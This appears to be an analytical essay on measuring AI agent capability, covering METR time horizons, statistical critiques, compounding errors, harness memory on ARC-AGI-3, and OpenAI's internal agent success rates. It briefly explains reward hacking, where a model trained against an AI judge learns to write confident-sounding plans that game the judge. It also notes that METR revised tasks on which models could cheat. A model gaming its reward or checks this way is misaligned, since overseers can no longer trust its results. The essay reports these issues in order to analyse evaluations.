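The 50% success rate is an average over tasks with very different results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found similar consistency across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a given task ended the same way, while their version of METR's curve would predict about 60% if runs were independent. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on six different tasks. This is a problem for measuring performance on long tasks, because METR has few of them.

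An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a day's work in somebody's job. The people METR times start each task without prior context. A programmer who had worked on the same code for years might finish an eight-hour task in a fraction of the time. Jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. The figure covers only a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

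OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The table gives 50% horizons on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. The rows from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the figures for Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

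| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
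| Claude Mythos Preview | on METR's chart from May 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The January figures for recent models are somewhat too high. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

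The intervals are wide even in the middle of the table. GPT-5's interval extends from about two to eight hours and includes the estimate for Opus 4.5. METR calculates them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks and runs from the data and recomputing the horizon for each one. An interval therefore reflects how much the estimate would change with a different sample of similar tasks, but not any error that all the tasks share.

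To find the growth rate, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. The slope gives a doubling time of 196 days (a little over six months, which METR rounds to seven) measured from 2019, 131 days measured from 2023 and 89 days measured from 2024.

These rates also depend on the choice of tasks. To create Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could cheat. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These shifts shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR also moved to different testing software, but found that this explained little of the change. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly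 different mix of difficulty.

The bigger problem with Time Horizon 1.1 was that it had too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, over twice as many as before, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the others take. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence to set an upper limit on its horizon, and the interval around the estimate extended to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein warning that the result was "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but Lee points out that this apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

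When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In June it got three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. A time horizon is supposed to summarize a model's results in one number, so the conflicting values meant that the test no longer worked for models at that level.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It introduced a new set of tasks, TH2, and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, which amounts to a tenfold increase in a year. That rate is between the two that METR had found in January for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),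 the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that called for judgement.

### Does the scale mean the same thing all the way up?

METR's chart gives a tenfold increase the same height wherever it occurs. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether it deserves the same height, using METR's own results for the 228 tasks and 26 models. The standard formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log<sub>2</sub> *t* with a flexible function *f*:

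$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

The function converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can never decrease, and it is the same for all the models.

The function was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 25-minute task is not much harder for the models than a 3-minute one. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon most of the way from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires the model to solve tasks that are much harder for it.

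To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the results on the ones they had set aside. Both new statistical models beat the standard approach on all 12 accuracy measures. The improvement came mostly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date largely from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide, so the correction changes the early part of the chart much more than the recent horizons.

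Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. The standard formula never uses release dates, so it cannot build steady growth into the results. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. But they warn that tasks of several days or weeks may not continue the straight line. Difficulty could level off again or rise steeply, and METR would have to check this separately for the long tasks it adds.

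Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that no measure of AI has a unit like the degree Celsius, which always means the same increase in heat. If he is right, the finding that horizons double every few months describes task lengths, and whether capability itself is growing exponentially has no clear answer. The chart is still useful to someone deciding which programming jobs to hand to an agent, since they care about task length anyway.

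The choice of a logistic curve matters less than one might expect. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), a commenter points out that many curves produce the same exponential trend.

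Critics also disagree about the 50% threshold. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it a low bar and says that unreliability, the main weakness of these systems, hardly shows up in a test that allows failure half the time. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels. That expectation is untested, and because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, their similar growth is weaker evidence than it seems. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a fixed threshold probably understates progress, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer, which makes the threshold a harsher standard relative to human performance. Comparing AI with people at each task length avoids this problem, but it produces the figure in the post's title, which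 is more than 800,000 years, and the author concedes that such estimates are very sensitive to the human data.

### How much depends on the human timings

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark, because the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed are a small, biased sample of METR's peers. That the tasks are contrived is a good reason not to apply the horizons to ordinary jobs, but the chart still shows that models have improved at those tasks. Whether the sample undermines the trend depends on what kind of error it introduces.

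Suppose METR's professionals are all twice as fast as typical engineers. Every task would then take a typical engineer twice as long as METR's estimate, and every time horizon would double too. On a logarithmic chart, this moves all the points up by the same distance and does not change the slope. The doubling time would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) tested the effect of several such errors on METR's results. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when it rests on a few attempts or an informed guess. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere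 from about 5 to 28 hours before any other uncertainty. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, although a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task is long. Accounting for these attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

This is a pseudonymous forum post, and AI wrote almost all of its code, but the code is public and the main result is what one would expect from the arithmetic of a shared error. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that could not be tested with the available data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

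Errors in the estimated times of long tasks could have the opposite effect. The measured horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.5 months. If METR had overestimated the length of the long tasks by a factor of two and got the short ones right, there would have been 6.7 doublings, or one every 5.2 months. Growth since 2023 would still be rapid, but an error of that size matters more over a shorter period. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, and the 14 months from there to Opus 4.6 give a doubling time of 3.4 months. Correcting for the same error would lengthen it to 4.4 months. The evidence that horizons have grown exponentially is therefore stronger than the evidence that their growth has recently sped up.

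## Why long tasks fail: compounding errors, memory and learning on the job

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because a long task gives it more chances to make one. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p<sup>n</sup>*. The number of steps at which the agent has an even chance of success is

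$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% this rises to about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that tiny gains in accuracy can therefore hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish. Doubling the length from 69 steps to 138 requires an improvement from 99% to 99.5%, and doubling it again requires only 99.75%. On a benchmark made of single steps, these shrinking gains would look as if progress were stopping.

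The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake and that mistakes are as likely at step 600 as at step 6. Coding agents routinely violate the first assumption by rerunning tests and fixing what they broke. Whether they make mistakes at a steady rate is harder to determine.

### Do agents have a half-life?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to METR's time horizons. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task but only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This would explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't reliably do a sixteen-hour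 one by working for longer.

Under a constant failure rate, the horizon at any success rate *q* is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon:

$$\frac{t_q}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 as long. METR then estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months, so Ord expected the 99% horizon to reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR published in November 2026, the lag would be a little under two years.

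The model fitted the best agent of early 2025 fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The fit was worse for later agents. The ratio was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5. The model predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, but METR measured 27. METR's 80% figures are uncertain, but this one would have to be off by a factor of about three for the model to fit.

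Human performance doesn't fit a constant failure rate either. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may combine results from people of different ability.

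In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. He had been persuaded by a reanalysis using the Weibull curve, which has one more adjustable number:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *s* sets the overall scale. When κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when κ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At κ = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is roughly 1/1,160 of it. So an agent with a falling failure rate does better than Ord first thought on very long tasks and worse on short ones. He also noted that METR's own curve fits the data about equally well but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and concluded that nobody knows how long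 a task agents can complete 99% of the time.

A more basic problem with reading κ as a fact about how agents work is that a mix of hard and easy tasks can make an agent's failure rate appear to fall over time when it is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. An agent would complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks, so it would seem to fail often in the first hour and rarely in the second. This happens because it fails nearly all the hard tasks at either length, while it fails the easy ones at a low, steady rate. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

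Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no success curve of the kind METR fits can show that failure rates fall within a task. But METR runs each task several times, and Zhao found a way to use the repeats. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed on both of two attempts at the same one-hour task as on a single attempt at a two-hour task. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the failure rate rises during a task, the agent is more likely to fail in the second hour than in the first, so two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a task shorter than two hours.

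For the five strongest models in METR's original data, succeeding twice at a task was typically about as likely as succeeding once at a task only 1.3 times as long. That points to a rising failure rate, the opposite of what Ord had concluded. I would not rely on it much, because the pattern disappears in METR's newer data when the analysis includes only tasks that people actually timed. Zhao also offers another explanation, that a task that takes people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI. METR's data can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't include the same task at different lengths.

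### Models misled by their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues built a task that can be made any length. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

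The first tests used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, told to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Larger models completed considerably more turns before making an error, even though the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required.

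The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with correct or incorrect ones, then checked its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so the length of the conversation did some harm by itself. This effect almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But the more errors were planted in the conversation, the more new errors every model made, including the largest ones. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and another wrong sum is a plausible way to continue a page of wrong sums.

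Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out their thinking before they answer, did not have this problem. Reasoning versions of the same open models stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because the training taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely one, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the record. Deleting old turns also helped the ordinary models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem.

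A further test measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest open models could add no more than six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Assuming a constant error rate and independent errors, GPT-5 made one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 one in about 1,900. Their accuracy per step was therefore 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference too small for any ordinary benchmark to detect.

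The experiment tested 2025 models on adding numbers, which is far simpler than running a project. But it shows that failure rates can rise as a task goes on, and that training can prevent this.

### Was it a failure of reasoning?

The experiment was partly a reply to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models increasingly long puzzles. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models were not reasoning in the way they appeared to.

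One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. Suppose a model has learned the method perfectly and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time. It will solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks (127 moves), 36% of the time with 10 disks (1,023 moves), and less than 2% of the time with 12 disks (4,095 moves). The success rate appears to collapse suddenly when plotted against the number of disks, even though the model's method and its accuracy on each move stay the same.

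Sinha and colleagues argue that this is roughly what happened. The models in Apple's test must have had the correct plan, since they followed it for many moves before making a mistake. I find this explanation convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, but the models still failed to solve the puzzle. A model that can write and run code can easily avoid the problem, since a few lines of code will make all the moves without error. But Sinha and colleagues caution that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program.

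*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how language models solved the 20-disk puzzle, choosing all 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to a separate agent, so no agent had to deal with a long history of other agents' mistakes. For each move, it sampled several answers and chose one by vote. It also discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, a step the researchers call red-flagging.

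In one version of the voting, the first answer to get three votes wins. If a single answer is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a wrong move gets three votes before the right one does about once in 100 million moves. The chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake is then about 99%, compared with about 1 in 10<sup>456</sup> without voting. Red-flagging matters because errors are not really independent. If something about a particular position leads the model to make an error, it will give the same wrong answer repeatedly, and voting won't help.

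The voting has to happen at every step. When Sinha and colleagues had models vote only on the final result of a long sum, the models could handle only slightly longer sums. The Tower of Hanoi is ideal for voting on each step, because a simple rule determines every move and a single line of text describes the whole position. Someone debugging a large program, by contrast, doesn't know the steps in advance and may not notice a mistake until much later. So the million-step run shows only that errors need not compound in work that someone has already divided into small steps with clear right answers.

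### What an agent remembers

An agent can also fail because it loses track of what it has done. All the information a model has about the current job must fit into its context window, the text it can take in at once. This includes the instructions, the files it has read, its own earlier actions and any reasoning the harness has kept. A long job eventually fills the window, and the harness has to make room.

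The crudest way to fit a long task into a model's context window is truncation, where the harness deletes the oldest text. Another is compaction, where the model summarizes the conversation so far and continues from the summary. An agent can also keep notes in a file and reopen them later. All of these methods change only the text that the model reads. Its parameters stay as they were at the end of training, so if someone deletes the notes and opens a new conversation, the agent retains nothing from its earlier work.

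### ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

A test released in March 2026 shows how much this kind of memory can do. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, has long argued that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new skills, not in how many it already has. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) applies this idea by introducing 135 small video games, which the foundation's own studio designed to be unlike existing games and one another.

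Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player has to work from basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can block each other. Early levels teach the rules and later levels combine them. The Foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept the rest private, setting aside 55 of those for testing commercial models.

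*VISTA* (2026) reports that the human study involved 486 members of the public with no special training. Ten of them tried each game, with a limit of 30 minutes, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

A player's score depends on how many actions it takes to finish a level. If a fairly typical successful human needs *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores

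$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level counts for nothing. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved a lot of levels slowly, or that it hardly solved any.

When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had completed the long adventure game *Pokémon FireRed* and a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out too late to be in its training data.

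In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI examined how the model was playing and blamed the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and using summaries instead of deletion. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

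This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that deleting the past made models more accurate, because the tasks differ in what the model needs from the past. To keep a running sum, a model needs only the current total, and old turns can only mislead it. When it plays an unfamiliar game, it needs its earlier reasoning because that is where it worked out the rules.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, scored 62.7% on the private games in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

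| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra needed almost no reasoning between moves. The odd result in the table is that Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning in the Standard harness, twice its score at low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

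Compared like for like, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra in about two months. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake.

The Standard harness treats all models alike, so its score is better for ranking them. For comparing Astra with people, I think the 99.9% score is fairer, since the human players could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. OpenAI also uses the adapter's memory features in its ordinary products; they were not designed for these games.

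This distinguishes them from the harnesses that the Foundation had warned about. The Foundation had hired researchers to look at three of the public games and then write harnesses. One of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Someone who knows the games can build much of the solution into the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where a system called Tycho has 100% on the public games, is therefore not good evidence about what models can learn.

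With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI systems learned to finish the games. Astra took notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording positions, rules and the next few moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols, and wrote one program to find its way, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols.

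The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses. There is some doubt about how new the games were to Astra. The Foundation believes that developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the right colour code for those puzzles without being told it. A developer could likewise train a model on thousands of imitation games. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this harder, but outsiders can't see what OpenAI trained Astra on.

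### Does an agent have to keep learning?

Astra learned the rules of dozens of games without any change to its parameters. This is relevant to a long-running disagreement about whether continual learning is the main thing AI systems still lack.

A new employee is often not much use in the first week but very useful after a year, having absorbed hundreds of corrections and small facts that nobody wrote down. An agent with fixed parameters can carry over only what is in its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage for much the same reason.

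*agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns this into an argument about money. It combines Ord's half-life with the cost of running agents. If an agent fails at a constant rate and has to start again after each failure, the expected cost of one success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a human's cost grows only in proportion to it. Suppose the agent has a half-life *H*, costs *a* for each hour of human work it attempts, and competes with a person who costs *w* an hour. It is cheaper than the person only for tasks shorter than

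$$t = H \log_2 \frac{w}{a}$$

An agent that costs a hundredth as much as a person is worth using on tasks up to 6.6 half-lives long. Making the agent another ten times cheaper raises this limit only to 10 half-lives, while doubling the half-life doubles the limit. According to the post, longer half-lives depend on a breakthrough in continual learning, which some people expect in 5 to 20 years.

The arithmetic is right, but I doubt the argument's last step. METR's time horizons have grown enormously since 2023, even though none of the models on its chart kept learning after training. An agent that can save and check its work along the way doesn't have to start again after each failure. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which Ord himself no longer believes in.

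People who think that long contexts will be enough can also cite ARC-AGI-3. Given decent notes and summaries, Astra learned an unfamiliar set of rules as efficiently as a person. A year earlier, it would have been reasonable to say that a model with fixed parameters couldn't do this.

Neither result tests learning over months. METR's tasks require no prior context. People finish most of the ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, and the rules never change. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world and does not claim that Astra is AGI. A summary that preserves everything important about a short game may lose a lot when it has to cover a year of meetings, and the agent can't know in advance which details it will need.

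Some systems do change their parameters while they work. In test-time training, the system briefly trains the model on the few examples that come with a puzzle, then answers. This technique produced the best result in the Foundation's 2024 competition, 53.5% on the private puzzles of the Foundation's first test. The winners of the 2025 competition used it with a small 4-billion-parameter model and scored 24% on the harder second test. But the system adapts the model to one puzzle at a time, so its learning does not yet build up as a person's does over a career. Repeatedly training a model on new material also tends to damage what it learned earlier, which is one reason developers keep their products' parameters fixed and rely on notes.

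A direct test of how much continual learning matters would compare two copies of a model on the same job, one that had been doing it for three months and one that started today with a good handover document. If the experienced copy did no better, continual learning would matter less than its advocates think. If it did much better, the next step would be to test whether longer notes could close the gap.

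## Open-ended work and judgement

Much skilled work has no correct answer to check against. For example, a researcher has to decide which experiment deserves a month of computing time, and a programmer has to judge whether code that runs correctly today will be hard to maintain next year. Frontier models are noticeably worse at such decisions than at proving theorems. How much worse is uncertain, because without correct answers it is hard to measure how well models do this work, as well as to train them for it.

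### Training and testing without an exact check

A program can mark 16 solutions to a competition problem in seconds. Suppose a model has to write research plans, and an expert needs half an hour to mark each one. Marking 16 plans for each of 1,000 problems would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Training on those marks would change the model, so the developer would then need experts to mark a new set of plans.

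Another AI model can stand in for the expert. If this judge is right with probability *a*, whether the plan is good or bad, then a good plan earns an average reward of *a* and a bad one earns 1 − *a*. The difference between them is what the model learns from:

$$a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$$

A perfect checker gives a difference of 1, a coin toss gives 0, and a judge that is right 70% of the time gives 0.4. Random mistakes mostly slow training, since they average out over thousands of attempts, but consistent mistakes do more damage. If the judge favours long plans that sound confident, the model learns to write them, which is reward hacking with a judge in place of a test suite.

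Even a good judge can't assess some work right away. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A direction may take a year to produce results, and by then it is hard to tell whether the choice was wise or lucky.

Recent progress roughly follows this divide. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

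Testers face a similar problem, because to score a task automatically they have to fix the goal and the form of the answer in advance, which removes part of what makes the work difficult. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Witkin quotes METR's own list of the ways its original tasks differ from real ones. None of those tasks involved other autonomous agents, and few required the model to use a limited resource sparingly.

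### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that no program could score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. METR designs such evaluations itself, so its staff can recognise a good one even if they can't write down a rule for it. The researchers judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

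How much we can conclude from finding no useful designs depends on how many designs there were. If each of a model's designs had a 26% chance of being useful, a set of ten would still contain no useful ones about one time in twenty. The conclusion also depends on how often METR's staff find a colleague's proposal useful, since many human ideas for evaluations turn out not to be.

METR's grades do show improvement on this task. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These grades are compatible with the zero if the bar is lower than actual usefulness, because a design can be competent without METR learning anything it wants to know from it. But the grades have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify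 tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. The material was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) had used two months earlier as one of five tasks in its evaluation of Opus 5.5. Because no experiment can establish the correct score for an argument, testers can instead collect ratings from people who are good at this kind of reasoning and check whether a model's scores come as close to theirs as another person's would.

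A test like this measures agreement with the raters, so a model that identified a flaw they had all missed would lose points for it. That seems unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, but it will matter more as models improve. The skill is useful well outside philosophy, because researchers often have to reject a line of argument before anyone spends money testing it.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

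### What agents get done at OpenAI

OpenAI has different evidence, drawn from the requests its own researchers give to coding agents. These are real tasks, with the missing context and partly stated goals that benchmark designers remove. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI reported that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate had risen from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. As in METR's tests, these times are estimates of how long a person would take.

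These requests had no hidden tests, so OpenAI needed another way to count successes. For an earlier report in September, it used an AI agent to classify sessions as successes or failures and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. It found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI updated the method for November, according to Naam, and the November rates are for work that agents completed on their own.

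If OpenAI still left out uncertain cases in November, and a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks had no clear outcome, the true success rate for those tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The excluded tasks are also likely to be the ones that depend most on judgement, because their outcomes are the hardest for a classifier to determine.

Success varied widely with the type of work. The figures in the table all come from OpenAI's November report, some directly and others as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single kinds of task, so they may overlap.

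| Type of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

The ranking in the table depends on more than ease of checking. Inference code comes last even though engineers can test and time it, while communication, which has no exact check, comes near the top. Task length may be part of the reason, since looking in on a training run is probably a smaller job than rewriting the software that serves a model. The method of counting successes may also matter, because an AI judge can easily accept a plausible summary that a researcher would find shallow, but code that crashes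 is hard to mistake for a success.

Compared with METR's result, the 29% for building environments suggests that agents that do very well once somebody has set up a check are much worse at setting one up. An environment of this kind is a task with a scoring rule attached, so whoever builds it has to decide what counts as success.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). As a hypothetical example, suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If easy tasks grow from 26% of requests in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate still rises from 23% to 46%.

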